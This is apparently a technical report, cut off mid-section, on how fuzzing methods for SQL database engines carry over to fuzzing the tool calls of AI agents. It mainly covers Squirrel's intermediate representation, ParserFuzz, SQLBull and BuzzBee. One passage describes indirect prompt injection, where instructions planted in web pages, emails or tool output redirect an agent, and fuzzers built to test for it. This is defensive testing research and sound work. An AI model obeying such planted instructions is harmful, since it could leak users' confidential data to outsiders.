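# Fuzzing the tool calls of AI agents: what carries over from testing database engines

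## What are fuzzing and tool calls?

Fuzzing is a way of testing software by running it on many automatically generated or altered inputs and watching for failures. The name dates from 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Cisco have since made fuzzing part of their software development, as Manès, Han and colleagues describe in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018).

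Database engines, the programs that store data and answer queries in the language SQL, are hard to fuzz because they reject almost any random string before executing it. Researchers therefore built fuzzers that alter queries in a structured form and keep them valid. AI agents also work through structured requests. A language model emits a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. Since 2025, researchers have published fuzzers for agents and their tools. This report is about which parts of the database method still work there.

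### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer needs a program to test, a source of inputs, and an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether a run has failed. The oldest oracle is whether the program crashed. Manès and colleagues broaden this to any security policy that a tester can check by watching the program run.

A fuzzer that only throws random inputs at a program learns nothing from one run to the next. Coverage-guided fuzzing gives it a memory. AFL++, a widely used open-source fuzzer, works roughly as follows, in a slightly simplified version of the account in AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach*:

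1. Choose a seed, which is an existing input, from a queue. The tester supplies the first few, usually ordinary and well formed.
2. Mutate it. AFL++ flips bits, adds small integers, deletes or duplicates blocks of bytes, and sometimes splices two inputs together.
3. Run the program on the mutant. The tester has compiled the program with instrumentation, a few extra instructions at each branch that log which way execution went.
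4. If the log contains a jump that no earlier input caused, put the mutant in the queue as a new seed. Otherwise throw it away.
5. If the oracle fires, save the mutant and report it. In AFL++ that means a fatal signal, such as the one that follows an illegal memory access, or a run that exceeds a time limit.

The loop then repeats, possibly for days or weeks, so speed matters. AFL++'s developers recommend more than 500 runs a second and warn that a job with fewer than 100 will probably take very long.

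The jumps in step 4 are called edges. A program consists of basic blocks, which are stretches of code that run straight through. An edge leads from one block to another, and edge coverage records which edges the program takes for a given input. Suppose one input makes a program run blocks A, B, C, D and E in that order, and another makes it run A, B, D, C and E. A record of blocks alone would show nothing new. But the edges from B to D, D to C and C to E are new, so the fuzzer keeps the second input. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which is old but still sound on this principle, argues that security bugs come more often from unexpected transitions between blocks than from reaching a new block. The fuzzer also counts roughly how often the program takes each edge. A block that runs twice instead of once counts as new behaviour, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not.

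The same document includes a small experiment on how much the feedback helps. It fuzzed GNU patch, a program that applies a list of changes to a file, starting from a single dummy text file that reached 163 edges. Blind mutation, with a comparable number of runs, reached 265. The fuzzer reached 1,130 edges when it kept inputs that hit new blocks, 2,070 when it kept those that hit new edges, and 2,597 when it also used the counts. The best input from blind mutation got only the first four bytes of a valid change list right, while the fuzzer with edge coverage produced a complete one. The experiment covered one program and a single pass through the queue, so the exact ratios mean little, but it clearly shows that feedback can let a fuzzer build up structure piece by piece without a grammar.

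Edge feedback makes AFL++ a greybox fuzzer. A black-box fuzzer observes only the program's inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals, typically by solving for inputs that would satisfy its branch conditions, which makes its runs much slower. Greybox fuzzers use only partial information about the internals so they can test more inputs. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between these categories are not always clear.

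Fuzzers also differ in where their inputs come from. A mutation-based fuzzer alters seeds, while a generation-based one writes inputs from scratch using a grammar or other model of the language. Generated inputs therefore parse, but without feedback the fuzzer spends much of its effort on inputs that the program handles in the same way. Even so, SQLsmith, a black-box generator of random SQL, had found 118 bugs in five years by the time Wang, Wu and colleagues wrote *Industry Practice of Coverage-Guided Enterprise-Level DBMS Fuzzing* (2021). When they ran it on large databases, its coverage kept growing, but far more slowly than under coverage guidance.

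### What a database does with a query

A modern database engine handles a query in four stages, and *SQUIRREL* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives these stages as the reason databases are hard to fuzz. The engine first parses the query, breaking it into tokens and checking them against the grammar. It then validates the result, checking that the tables exist and that it is clear which column each name refers to. Next, the optimiser draws up several plans and picks the one it estimates to be most efficient. Finally, the engine executes that plan and returns the rows. If parsing or validation fails, the engine stops immediately and returns an error message.

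Parsing checks whether an input is syntactically valid, meaning that it follows the grammar or schema of the input language. Validation checks whether it is semantically valid, meaning that it also follows rules beyond the grammar, such as the rule that a named table must exist. Random mutation tends to produce syntax errors. For example, flipping the last bit of the S in SELECT changes the keyword to RELECT, which a SQL parser rejects. A generator that works from a grammar avoids such errors, but it may well produce a syntactically valid query on a table t3 that the database does not contain.

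Zhong and colleagues measured how much this matters by running AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, on the database SQLite for 24 hours. Of the 20 million queries it produced, about 30% were syntactically correct and only 4% passed the semantic check. In samples of 20,000 queries each, fully valid queries reached 19,291 distinct branches of SQLite's code, compared with 12,811 for queries with semantic errors and 9,809 for those with syntax errors. Rejected queries can still expose bugs in the parser, but they never reach the code that plans, optimises and executes queries, which makes up most of a database engine. Squirrel, the fuzzer the paper introduces, addresses this by mutating queries in an intermediate representation, a structured form that preserves the grammar.

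### What happens to a tool call

An LLM agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and choosing again. The tools are ordinary functions that might read a file, send an email or query a database. The model doesn't execute anything itself. In *How tool use works*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the shape of their inputs, and the model determines when and how to call them.

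The orchestrator is the software between the model and the tools. It gives the model a description of each tool, parses the tool call the model returns, passes it to the right function and adds the result to the model's next input. Each description contains a name, a plain-language explanation and a schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types in machine-readable form.

Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024 for connecting agents to external tools. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The application that contains the model uses a client to connect to an MCP server, which provides the tools. The client first requests a list of the tools and later sends the calls.

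A weather tool makes a convenient example. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the schema for such a tool requires two fields: a location, which can be any string, and units, which must be either "celsius" or "fahrenheit". Put into the message format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), and without the metadata that accompany every real request, a call to it looks like this:

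```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": {
      "location": "Lisbon",
      "units": "celsius"
    }
  }
}
```

Say a user has asked whether to pack a coat for Lisbon. The model produces only the tool's name and the two arguments. The orchestrator extracts them, and its MCP client adds the surrounding envelope and sends the message to the server. There, library code decodes the JSON, parses it into a typed message and dispatches it to the function that handles the call, as Sun, Liu and colleagues describe in *MCPGuard* (2026). Before the tool acts on the arguments, the server has to check them against the schema. It should reject a call with no location, or with the units set to "kelvin". The tool's own code then looks up Lisbon and returns a temperature. The orchestrator adds this to the conversation, and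 the model either answers the user or produces another call.

Some of the checking can happen even earlier, while the model is writing the call. The strict mode described in Anthropic's *Strict tool use* restricts the model at each step to continuations that the schema permits, so it cannot write "kelvin" if the schema does not allow it. OpenAI has a similar mode and recommends always leaving it on.

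It can still write "Atlantis", which is a valid string, so the call is syntactically valid and fails only inside the tool. A shopping tool has the same problem in a form much closer to SQL. One call creates a basket and returns an identifier, and a later call that adds an item must include that identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions from the protocol, so a server that must keep state between calls now relies on such identifiers, passed as ordinary arguments. The schema treats a basket identifier as just a string, so a mutated call with an invented one is still syntactically valid, but it has the same defect as a query about a table that does not exist.

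Model Context Protocol also has two kinds of error reply, but they don't correspond exactly to syntax and semantics. An unknown tool or a malformed request produces a protocol error. A departure date in the past produces a tool execution error, as does a date in the wrong format. The model can use a tool execution error to correct the value and try again.

Laid side by side, the two pipelines look like this:

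| Stage | SQL query | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A person or an application writes it | A language model generates it |
| Form | SQL text under a grammar | Tool name and JSON arguments under a schema |
| Syntactic check | The parser rejects RELECT | The decoder rejects broken JSON; the schema check rejects "kelvin" |
| Semantic check | The engine's validator rejects a missing table | The tool's code rejects a missing basket, if its developer wrote that check |
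| Planning | The optimiser picks a plan | No counterpart inside the call |
| Execution | The engine reads or writes rows | The tool's code opens files, contacts servers and so on |
| After the result | The engine returns rows to the client | The model reads the result and may choose another call |

Databases and agents correspond fairly well in the middle of the table, apart from planning, though not at the ends. A database tester can start when the query arrives, but much of what can go wrong with an agent has already happened by the time there is a call to check.

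### Testing the tool, or testing the choice

A tester can send mutated calls directly to the tool, without running a model. This requires a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's output into calls on the software under test. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *ToFu*. They argue that a tool should treat every argument that fits the schema as potentially hostile, because text from users, retrieved documents or other tools can end up in a call's arguments. They treat how an attacker would get a particular value into a call as a separate question. The fuzzing loop applies almost unchanged, because a tool is ordinary code that a tester can often instrument. Their harness mutates the arguments but not the structure of the request, since most requests with randomly changed bytes would be rejected, much as with SQL.

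The alternative is to leave the tools as they are and mutate what the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. This tests the model's choice of calls. The danger is indirect prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in such content to change what the agent does. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a greybox fuzzer for this in *VeriGrey*. They argue that code coverage is a poor guide for it because the agent program's own code runs the same way whether the model picks the tool that reads a file or the one that modifies it. The difference arises in the neural network, which has no branches to log, so their fuzzer records the sequence of tools that the agent invokes.

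Randomness also makes agents harder to fuzz. According to the AFL++ documentation, a fuzzer has trouble telling the real effects of a mutation from phantom ones when the same input can take a program down different paths. A SQLite query that generates a random number is enough to cause some of this trouble, and agents normally vary from run to run.

Finding a fault in a tool is different from finding a fault in how an agent chooses to use it. A tool may mishandle an argument that no attacker could get a model to send, while an agent may email a confidential file to a stranger through a mail tool that works as documented.

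Whether database fuzzing carries over to agents therefore depends on three problems, and the answer to each may differ between testing the tool and testing the agent's choice of calls. One problem is keeping inputs valid. A mutated query needs correct grammar and tables that exist, and a call sent straight to a tool needs to fit the schema and any other assumptions in the tool's code. Text that an agent reads doesn't have to pass a parser, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can recognise a planted instruction as irrelevant to the user's task and ignore it, which ends the test about as early as a syntax error would.

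Another is measuring new behaviour. Edges work for a database engine or a tool, but testing the model's choices requires a different measure, and the sequence of tools is one candidate. The last is recognising failure. Database fuzzers mostly detect crashes, though SQLancer, another black-box tester in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, also detects queries that return wrong results. A file tool that opens a document outside its permitted folder returns the contents and reports success without crashing.

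## How do database fuzzers keep a mutated query valid?

Squirrel keeps queries valid mainly by mutating an intermediate representation (IR) of each query instead of its text. It translates the query into IR, strips out the names and constants, mutates the remaining structure, and chooses new names to fit the new structure. It then converts the query back into SQL and runs it. Zhong and colleagues built Squirrel on AFL and replaced AFL's mutator, so the rest of the fuzzing loop works as before.

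A Squirrel test case usually contains several SQL statements. Each run starts with an empty database, so the test case has to create the tables it queries. Squirrel drops the database afterwards to limit the effect of one test on the next.

Zhong and colleagues follow one query on two small tables through most of their paper. Zhong (2023), in *Advanced Fuzzing Methods for Software Security*, a dissertation that includes the Squirrel work, shows what the tables contain. Table t1 has columns c1 and c2, with the rows (1, alice) and (2, bob). Table t2 has columns c5 and c6, with the rows (1, read) and (3, write). The query is:

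```sql
SELECT c2, c6 FROM t1, t2 WHERE t1.c1 = t2.c5
```

The query pairs rows of t1 with rows of t2 where c1 equals c5. Only the two rows that begin with 1 match, so the database returns "alice read".

### From SQL to a list of small statements

Squirrel first parses the query into a syntax tree. The root stands for the whole SELECT statement, the branches for its clauses, and the leaves for names such as c2. Squirrel then works through the tree from the leaves upwards and writes out a flat list of assignments. Each assignment, or IR statement, has these fields:

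- a type, which is the kind of grammar element, such as a column or a SELECT clause
- an operator, which holds any SQL keywords or mathematical symbols, split into a prefix, a middle and a suffix
- a left operand and a right operand, each of which is either another IR statement or empty
- a data value, such as c2
- a data type, such as "column name"

The operator has a prefix, a middle and a suffix because SQL keywords can come before, between and after the things they act on. In a statement of the form "CREATE trigger BEGIN list END", these are CREATE, BEGIN and END.

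The example query produces statements numbered up to V26, plus two extra ones called Va and Vb. These are the ones that matter most for the mutations:

| Statement | Type | Left operand | Right operand | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Column | Empty | Empty | Data value c2 |
| V2 | Column reference | V1 | Empty | |
| V3 | Expression | V2 | Empty | |
| V7 | Select list | V3 | V6, the matching expression for c6 | |
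| V8 | SELECT clause | Empty, but could hold DISTINCT | V7 | Prefix SELECT |
| Va | Unknown | V8 | V14, the FROM clause | |
| Vb | Unknown | Va | V25, the WHERE clause | |
| V26 | SELECT statement | Vb | Empty, but could hold ORDER BY | |

(The published listing has V6 as the right operand of V8. That would lose c2 from the query, so it is presumably a misprint for V7.)

Va and Vb exist because an IR statement can have at most two operands, and this SELECT statement has three clauses. When a tree node has more than two children, Squirrel puts them in a queue, takes the first two and joins them in a new statement. It gives that statement the type Unknown, since no node in the tree corresponds to it, and returns it to the front of the queue. Here it joins the SELECT and FROM clauses to make Va, then joins Va and the WHERE clause to make Vb.

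To get back to SQL, Squirrel starts at V26 and prints its prefix, left operand, middle, right operand and suffix, in that order. It handles each operand the same way until it reaches a statement that carries data, and then it prints the data.

Limiting each IR statement to two operands makes the mutator simpler to write. A node in a syntax tree may have one child or six, each with its own rules about what can go there. Every IR statement has the same shape, so a routine that can change the left and right operands works on the whole language. It can also change Va and Vb, which gives it slightly finer control than the tree would.

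Zhong and colleagues argue that mutating a syntax tree directly is as hard as mutating the SQL itself, because types are strictly constrained and the operations are complicated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Database Management System Fuzzing* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) repeats the argument, citing Squirrel. Neither paper compares Squirrel's IR with a version that mutates trees. BuzzBee, a later fuzzer that shares three authors with Squirrel, uses an IR with one node for every node of the syntax tree (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Generic Database Management System Fuzzing*). So the two-operand limit in Squirrel's IR is probably a convenience for the programmer rather than a requirement for validity.

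### Mutating the skeleton

Before mutating a query, Squirrel separates the query's structure (the SQL keywords and mathematical operators) from its data (everything else, including table names, column names and constants).

Random changes to the data in a query rarely help a fuzzer. If the fuzzer changes the 1 to 10 in "SELECT c FROM t WHERE c=1", SQLite follows almost the same path through its code. If the fuzzer replaces c with a column from some other table, the database rejects the query. But changing the equals sign to a greater-than sign makes SQLite run substantially different code.

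Squirrel therefore replaces every name with x, every number with 1 or 1.0, and every string with "a". The example query becomes a skeleton:

```sql
SELECT x, x FROM x, x WHERE x.x = x.x
```

Squirrel also keeps a library of skeleton fragments, indexed by IR type. The first fragments come from the seeds, which Zhong and colleagues took from each database's own unit tests. When a mutant reaches new code, Squirrel adds the mutant's fragments to the library. It keeps only one copy of each structure, so the queries with c=1 and c=10 share an entry, and it caps the library's size to save memory.

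Squirrel then goes through the IR statements and applies one of these mutations to each with some probability:

- **Insertion** fills an empty operand. Squirrel picks a fragment of the same type from the library and, if that fragment has something in the corresponding position, copies it over. V26 has an empty right operand, so another SELECT statement can supply an ORDER BY clause.
- **Replacement** swaps a statement or its operands for those of a library fragment of the same type. In the paper's example, a count takes the place of the select list.
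- **Deletion** empties a statement or one of its operands. Emptying the right operand of Vb removes the WHERE clause.

Applied separately to the example, they give these skeletons:

```sql
-- insertion
SELECT x, x FROM x, x WHERE x.x = x.x  -- unchanged
ORDER BY x                             -- new
-- replacement
SELECT count(x, x) FROM x, x WHERE x.x = x.x
-- deletion
SELECT x, x FROM x, x
```

Matching by type keeps the grammar mostly intact. Squirrel puts an ORDER BY clause in a position only if an earlier SELECT statement that parsed had one in the same position.

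Type matching is weakest for the type Unknown. Many unrelated intermediate statements share it, so two statements can match on type without being interchangeable. Zhong and colleagues accept this because loose matching is fast. As a final check, Squirrel converts each mutant back to SQL and parses it again. If the parse fails, it discards the mutant and tries another. This check uses Squirrel's own parser, so it catches only the errors that parser detects.

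Squirrel found one SQLite bug by building up a test case through small, valid changes. In 2009, SQLite's developers turned a safety check into an assertion, which the released program doesn't run, because they couldn't find a query that needed the check. It guarded against a GROUP BY clause inside an IN clause, which SQLite's grammar doesn't let anyone write. But SQLite sometimes marks a query as grouped internally when it joins two queries that remove duplicates. Squirrel reached this case from an ordinary test case in eight mutations (four insertions and four replacements). According to Zhong and colleagues, each mutation added a new structure and kept the test case valid.

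### Putting the names back

A mutated skeleton parses, but it has no usable names. Squirrel has to fill them in so that every table and column exists by the time a statement uses it. Zhong and colleagues call this step instantiation. They demonstrate it on the original skeleton, without the mutations above, and put three CREATE TABLE statements in front of it. Numbering the placeholders makes it possible to tell them apart:

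| Before instantiation | After instantiation |
|---|---|
| `CREATE TABLE x1 (x2 INT, x3 INT)` | `CREATE TABLE v1 (v2 INT, v3 INT)` |
| `CREATE TABLE x4 (x5 INT, x6 INT)` | `CREATE TABLE v4 (v5 INT, v6 INT)` |
| `CREATE TABLE x7 (x8 INT, x9 INT)` | `CREATE TABLE v7 (v8 INT, v9 INT)` |
| `SELECT x10, x11 FROM x12, x13 WHERE x14.x15 = x16.x17` | `SELECT v3, v6 FROM v1, v4 WHERE v1.v2 = v4.v5` |

To get from the left column to the right one, Squirrel needs more information about x12 than the fact that it is a table name. It therefore uses refined data types, which also record whether a placeholder defines a new item or uses an existing one, and where its name can come from. The placeholder x1 has the type CreateTable because it names a new table. Since x12 comes after FROM, it has the type UseAnyTable and can be any existing table. Since x14 comes after WHERE, it has the type UseFromTable and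 must be one of the tables listed after FROM. Squirrel can assign these types while it parses because they depend only on a placeholder's position in the syntax tree.

Relation rules then connect the types. Each rule names a target type, a source type, a relationship and a scope. The relationship is either "is an element of", as a column is an element of a table, or "is a", which means that both placeholders can carry the same name. The scope determines where Squirrel looks for the target: in the same statement, in other statements, anywhere, or at the nearest match. One of the rules is:

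(UseFromTable, UseTableColumn, isAnElement, nearest)

Under this rule, a column that follows a table name and a dot must belong to the nearest table of type UseFromTable. In the example, x15 must be a column of x14. Eight such rules apply to every database that Zhong and colleagues tested, and each database needs one or two more of its own.

With the types and rules in place, Squirrel fills in the names as follows:

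1. It makes a graph with one node for each placeholder.
2. For each placeholder that depends on another, it finds the earlier placeholders that the rules allow, picks one at random and draws an edge between them. For x12 the candidates are x1, x4 and x7, and in the example it picks x1.
3. Each node ends up with at most one parent, so the graph consists of one or more trees. Squirrel visits each tree from the top down and in the order of the statements, which ensures that it handles a definition before any use.
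4. It gives each definition a new, unique name. A placeholder that uses something takes either its parent's name or the name of one of its parent's elements.
5. It fills in constants with random values or values from a fixed list.

So x1, x12 and x14 all become v1. The placeholder x15 must be a column of v1, and Squirrel picks v2. If it had chosen x7 as the parent of x12, the finished query would have joined a different pair of tables, so one skeleton can yield many different queries. Squirrel also tracks which names exist and which columns belong to which tables. When a statement deletes a table, Squirrel removes the table's name from its records so that no later statement will use it.

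The fuzzer does all of this before the database runs anything, which is possible because in SQL whoever creates a table also chooses its name. In the shopping tool from the previous section, by contrast, the server issues the basket identifier, so a fuzzer can't fill in the second call until the first one has returned.

### Why some queries still fail

Squirrel makes a mutated query more likely to be valid but doesn't guarantee it. Between 12% and 32% of the queries it ran passed every check, depending on the database. Zhong and colleagues never aimed for 100%, and they cite an earlier proof that ensuring semantic correctness is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

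Most of the failures probably have more ordinary causes. The rules are about names, but databases also check other things. For example, PostgreSQL requires the values in a comparison to have compatible types, whereas MySQL only gives a warning and SQLite converts the values. Squirrel didn't model these types, although Zhong and colleagues planned to add them for PostgreSQL. They also wrote the relation rules by hand, covering only 133 clauses.

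Some skeletons can't produce a valid query. If a test case consists only of "SELECT x FROM x", no statement has created a table, so Squirrel has nothing to put after FROM and discards the test case. This tends to remove short queries, which are the most likely to have correct syntax, so instantiation can slightly lower the share of queries that parse.

Squirrel also relies on the test case to predict which tables will exist, so if a CREATE TABLE statement fails when it runs, every later statement that depends on that table fails too. *Parser Knows Best* (Liang and Hu, 2025) reports that the later fuzzer DynSQL deals with this by reading the database's state after each statement and using it to generate the next one. This is closer to what a tester would need for the basket identifier.

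### What it costs to add a database

Three-quarters of Squirrel's code (32,947 of 43,783 lines) belongs to the translator, which parses SQL and converts it to and from the IR. The mutator, which changes queries, has only 4,572 lines, and the instantiator, which fills in names, has 1,880.

Much of the translator carries over to a new database because SQL dialects overlap. For each database, one of Squirrel's developers spent a day adapting the parser and less than six hours writing the relation rules and a client, the program that sends queries to a database server. Zhong and colleagues estimate that adapting Squirrel to another database would take no more than two days. A newcomer would presumably need longer than the people who wrote the tool. Yang and colleagues describe the effort as non-trivial.

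The hand-written parser also limits what Squirrel can test. Liang and Hu give the example of a MySQL crash that requires a temporary table with an index on both an ordinary column and a calculated expression. Squirrel's IR can't represent an expression in an index, and its seeds contain no such index, so it couldn't find this bug however long it ran.

Other fuzzers avoid some of this work by leaving individual statements unchanged. Gao and colleagues describe tools that shuffle or delete whole statements within a test case. These tools need no model of SQL's grammar, but a shuffled test case may well use a table before creating it. Another tool keeps the old queries and changes the database, for instance by adding an index, so that the engine plans the same query differently. A fuzzer developer can also write SQL's rules in Alloy, a language for describing constraints, and use a solver to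 find queries that satisfy them. An Alloy model can require every selected column to come from a table in the FROM clause, which makes the queries more likely to be semantically valid than those from a plain grammar. But Gao and colleagues consider solvers slow for fuzzing in general.

### Using the database's own grammar

Most developers of popular databases write a grammar file, and a program called a parser generator turns it into the parser's code. ParserFuzz, the fuzzer that Liang and Hu introduce, reads the same file, picks some of its grammar rules and writes the query that they produce. This reverses the work of a parser, which starts with a query and works out which rules produced it.

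A grammar rule expands one symbol into others. For instance, a table reference can expand into a single table or into a join of two more table references. ParserFuzz starts at the top of the grammar and chooses one rule for each symbol until only keywords, names and constants are left. It needs no seeds, and it can use features that a tester might never think to include.

The main difficulty is recursion. An SQL expression can be two expressions joined by a plus sign, and each of those can expand in the same way, so a generator that chooses rules freely may never finish. ParserFuzz therefore sorts the grammar rules into three classes. Simple rules are certain to end within two steps. Complex rules refer back to themselves or expand into something large, such as a nested query. The rest are normal. ParserFuzz can choose any rule near the top of the tree, but below a certain depth it takes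 a simple rule if there is one, otherwise a normal rule, and a complex rule only if there is no other option. For example, a table reference at that depth will end as a plain table name.

When a statement reaches new code, ParserFuzz saves its syntax tree without the names and constants. Each time it needs a new statement, it has a 50% chance of mutating a saved tree instead of generating one from scratch. It picks a node in the tree, discards everything below it and generates a replacement from the grammar. In one of Liang and Hu's examples, this turns an INNER JOIN into an OUTER JOIN and leaves the rest of the query alone.

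When a statement reaches new coverage, ParserFuzz also rewards every rule that helped to build it. Liang and Hu treat the choice of rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. By default, ParserFuzz picks the rule with the highest known reward half the time and a random rule otherwise. Over time, it comes to prefer rules such as one that changes how the database sorts text over one that only produces a constant string.

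Liang and Hu built ParserFuzz on an earlier fuzzer called SQLRight and kept its method of filling in names. They also made every test follow a fixed order, with three statements that create tables, three that insert rows, two that create indexes, ten random statements and then ten SELECT queries. The random statements should therefore have something to refer to when they run.

Even a database's own grammar file doesn't contain all of its syntax rules. SQLite's file allows several join keywords in a row without restricting their order, so the grammar accepts "LEFT RIGHT JOIN" and a separate C function rejects it later. No general method can extract such checks from ordinary code, so Liang and Hu corrected the rules by hand. They also removed statements that change users, privileges or locks, because these can cut the fuzzer's connection or force the database to restart.

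### Working upwards from a chosen rule

In *Efficiently Detecting DBMS Bugs through Bottom-up Syntax-based SQL Generation* (2026), Liang and Liu argue that any generator that starts at the top of the grammar will spend most of its time on the rules near the top. A rule thirteen steps down appears in a query only if the generator makes the right choice at every earlier step.

Their example is a fatal error in DuckDB, another database engine. Triggering it requires a positional join, which matches rows by their position in the table and is thirteen layers down in the grammar. It also requires a correlated subquery, which is a nested query that refers to a value from the query around it and is eight layers down. A generator that starts from the top of the grammar will spend much of its effort on statements such as CREATE TABLE, which can't lead to either.

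SQLBull, their fuzzer, starts at the other end:

1. The tester chooses a part of the grammar to concentrate on. The default is SQL expressions, because features such as GROUP BY and ORDER BY depend on them.
2. SQLBull looks for all the rules that contain the current symbol, picks one at random and moves up to it. It repeats this until it reaches the top, then saves the route as a path.
3. It removes repetition from the path. If the route passes through an expression inside an expression inside another expression before reaching a WHERE clause, SQLBull keeps just one expression and the WHERE clause.
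4. To build a query, it takes a saved path and completes the parts that the path leaves open. It merges in other saved paths where they fit. Where none fits, or where recursion starts to build up, it works downwards from the open symbol and prefers rules that end quickly.

Every query built this way contains the feature the tester chose. Recursion is also less of a problem when working up the grammar, because SQLBull follows a single parent at each step and never uses the same rule twice in one climb. It is much worse when working down, since 66 of the 70 rules for an expression in DuckDB's grammar contain another expression.

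Liang and Liu built SQLBull on Squirrel's code. It keeps Squirrel's type-based mutations with saved paths as an extra source of fragments, and it fills in names by Squirrel's method. They say semantic validity isn't their subject, but SQLBull is still stricter than ParserFuzz about which queries it mutates further. A query has to reach new code and pass all of the database's checks.

Liang and Liu also criticise the bandit approach. Their top-down version of SQLBull, which uses this approach, favoured queries that were correct but trivial, such as a table name inside several pairs of brackets. The criticism applies only partly to ParserFuzz, because Liang and Liu's version rewarded queries for being accepted as well as for reaching new code, whereas Liang and Hu describe ParserFuzz as rewarding new code alone. A drawback of SQLBull is that someone has to decide in advance which part of the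 grammar is interesting.

### Databases that don't use SQL

ParserFuzz and SQLBull improve how a fuzzer explores grammar. BuzzBee focuses more on semantic validity, and it also has to work for databases that don't use SQL.

Zhong presents its predecessor, PolyGlot, as a generalisation of Squirrel to compilers and interpreters for many programming languages. The user supplies a grammar, some notes on what its symbols mean and a few seeds, and PolyGlot generates the translator. It has about 7,000 lines of code, a sixth of Squirrel's total, although it covers nine languages. Most of the language-specific work has moved into the user's descriptions.

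Yang and colleagues found that such descriptions don't suit every database, because they attach one fixed meaning to each position in the grammar. In Redis, which stores values under keys, one command saves a value in a named field and another adds a number to it. The addition works on a field that contains "123" and fails on one that contains "Hello". Both fields occupy the same position in the grammar, so a fuzzer has to look at the stored value to know which commands are valid. Similarly, in Cypher, a query language for graph databases, the same kind of symbol creates a variable in one part of a query and refers to an existing variable in another.

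BuzzBee reduces the meaning of every command to three operations. Define creates something, Use reads or updates it, and Invalidate deletes it. The user tags symbols in the grammar and writes an annotation file that assigns operations to the tags. To make an annotation depend on context, the user can add a short query that fetches the text of a neighbouring symbol, for example to record that a field belongs to the key k1. For anything more complicated, such as checking whether a stored value is a number, the user can write a small program.

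After each mutation, BuzzBee simulates these operations in the test case and keeps a table of what exists. It looks for names that the test case defines twice, uses before they exist, or uses after their deletion. It tries to repair these errors by renaming a repeated definition or by substituting something that does exist. If it can't, it drops the test case. Squirrel instead strips out all the names at the start and chooses a new name for each.

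BuzzBee also uses the table to decide what to mutate. Yang and colleagues point out that a valid test case can still be useless, since creating the same data a hundred times exercises very little code. Of the 2,643 commands they took from redis's test suite, only about 6% could use a key that an earlier command had created. When BuzzBee inserts or replaces something, it therefore favours commands that use or delete existing data, and it gives less weight to operations already in the test case.

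Describing a database to BuzzBee took an average of 123 lines across eight databases, ranging from 42 for AgensGraph to 496 for redis. Yang and colleagues drafted 100 lines in less than an hour. This doesn't include the grammars, which they found online for five of the databases and had to extract from the documentation for the other three.

Like Squirrel, BuzzBee produces some invalid tests, and Yang and colleagues didn't aim to eliminate them. They modelled the basic rules that matter most for fuzzing, left out many others, and in one case broke a rule on purpose. The redis command EXPIRE can make a key disappear, so its natural label is Invalidate, but with that label BuzzBee would never use an expired key again. When they changed the label to Use, BuzzBee kept sending commands to expired keys, and one of these tests crashed the server.

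## How much do validity and coverage feedback add in database testing?

Only 4% of the queries that AFL ran on SQLite were fully valid. In the samples that Zhong and colleagues compared, queries with correct syntax but semantic errors reached about 3,000 more branches than those with syntax errors, and fully valid queries reached roughly another 6,500. So correct names and references seem to add more branch coverage than correct grammar, at least in SQLite.

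Squirrel has to parse, translate and rename every query before running it, while AFL can use that time to run more queries, so these figures don't show that a fuzzer should put more effort into validity. To test whether the extra work helps, Zhong and colleagues compared Squirrel with other fuzzers and with versions of Squirrel that had some parts removed.

### Squirrel against other fuzzers

Squirrel found 63 bugs: 51 in SQLite over 40 days, 7 in MySQL over 11 days and 5 in MariaDB in one day. It found none in PostgreSQL over 11 days. Twelve of the bugs received CVE numbers, which identify publicly known security flaws. One of these let an attacker read SQLite's memory, including the remains of deleted databases.

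OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, had found 19 bugs in SQLite in about three years and 15 in MySQL in a few months. Zhong and colleagues found that all the MySQL bugs occurred before the parsing stage, on inputs that were random bits rather than SQL. Invalid inputs can clearly find bugs, but they find them in the small part of the program that handles input first.

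Totals like these depend on how long each team runs its tool, so Zhong and colleagues also ran Squirrel and five other fuzzers five times each, for 24 hours per run on one processor core. The others were AFL; the generator SQLsmith; Angora and QSYM, which analyse how a program's branches depend on its input; and GRIMOIRE, which recombines pieces of earlier inputs in a grammar-like way. Of these five, only AFL could run on all three databases (SQLite, PostgreSQL and MySQL).

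On SQLite, Squirrel hit its first crash within four minutes and collected about 600 distinct crashes. AFL hit its first after 32 minutes and collected 30, while QSYM hit its first after 14 minutes and collected 13. The other three fuzzers found none. But a fuzzer counts two crashes as distinct if they took different paths through the code, even if they have the same cause. Squirrel's roughly 600 crashes came from only two bugs, and AFL's and QSYM's all came from one. Zhong and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, patching SQLite every hour to fix whatever the fuzzers had found. Squirrel then found nine bugs, while AFL and QSYM still found only one.

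Squirrel also reached more new edges than its competitors in eight of nine comparisons. It reached 6.6 times as many as AFL on SQLite, 4.4 times as many on PostgreSQL and twice as many on MySQL. The exception was on PostgreSQL, where Squirrel reached 89% as many as SQLsmith, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. SQLsmith's developers built it around PostgreSQL's grammar, and nearly all its queries parsed on PostgreSQL, compared with 13% on SQLite.

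Zhong and colleagues found that Squirrel's share of semantically valid queries on PostgreSQL was 244 times SQLsmith's. If that ratio is accurate, SQLsmith produced almost no valid queries yet slightly outdid Squirrel on coverage. But Liang and Hu later measured a high rate of valid queries for SQLsmith, so the ratio may partly reflect how Zhong and colleagues set SQLsmith up.

### Removing one part at a time

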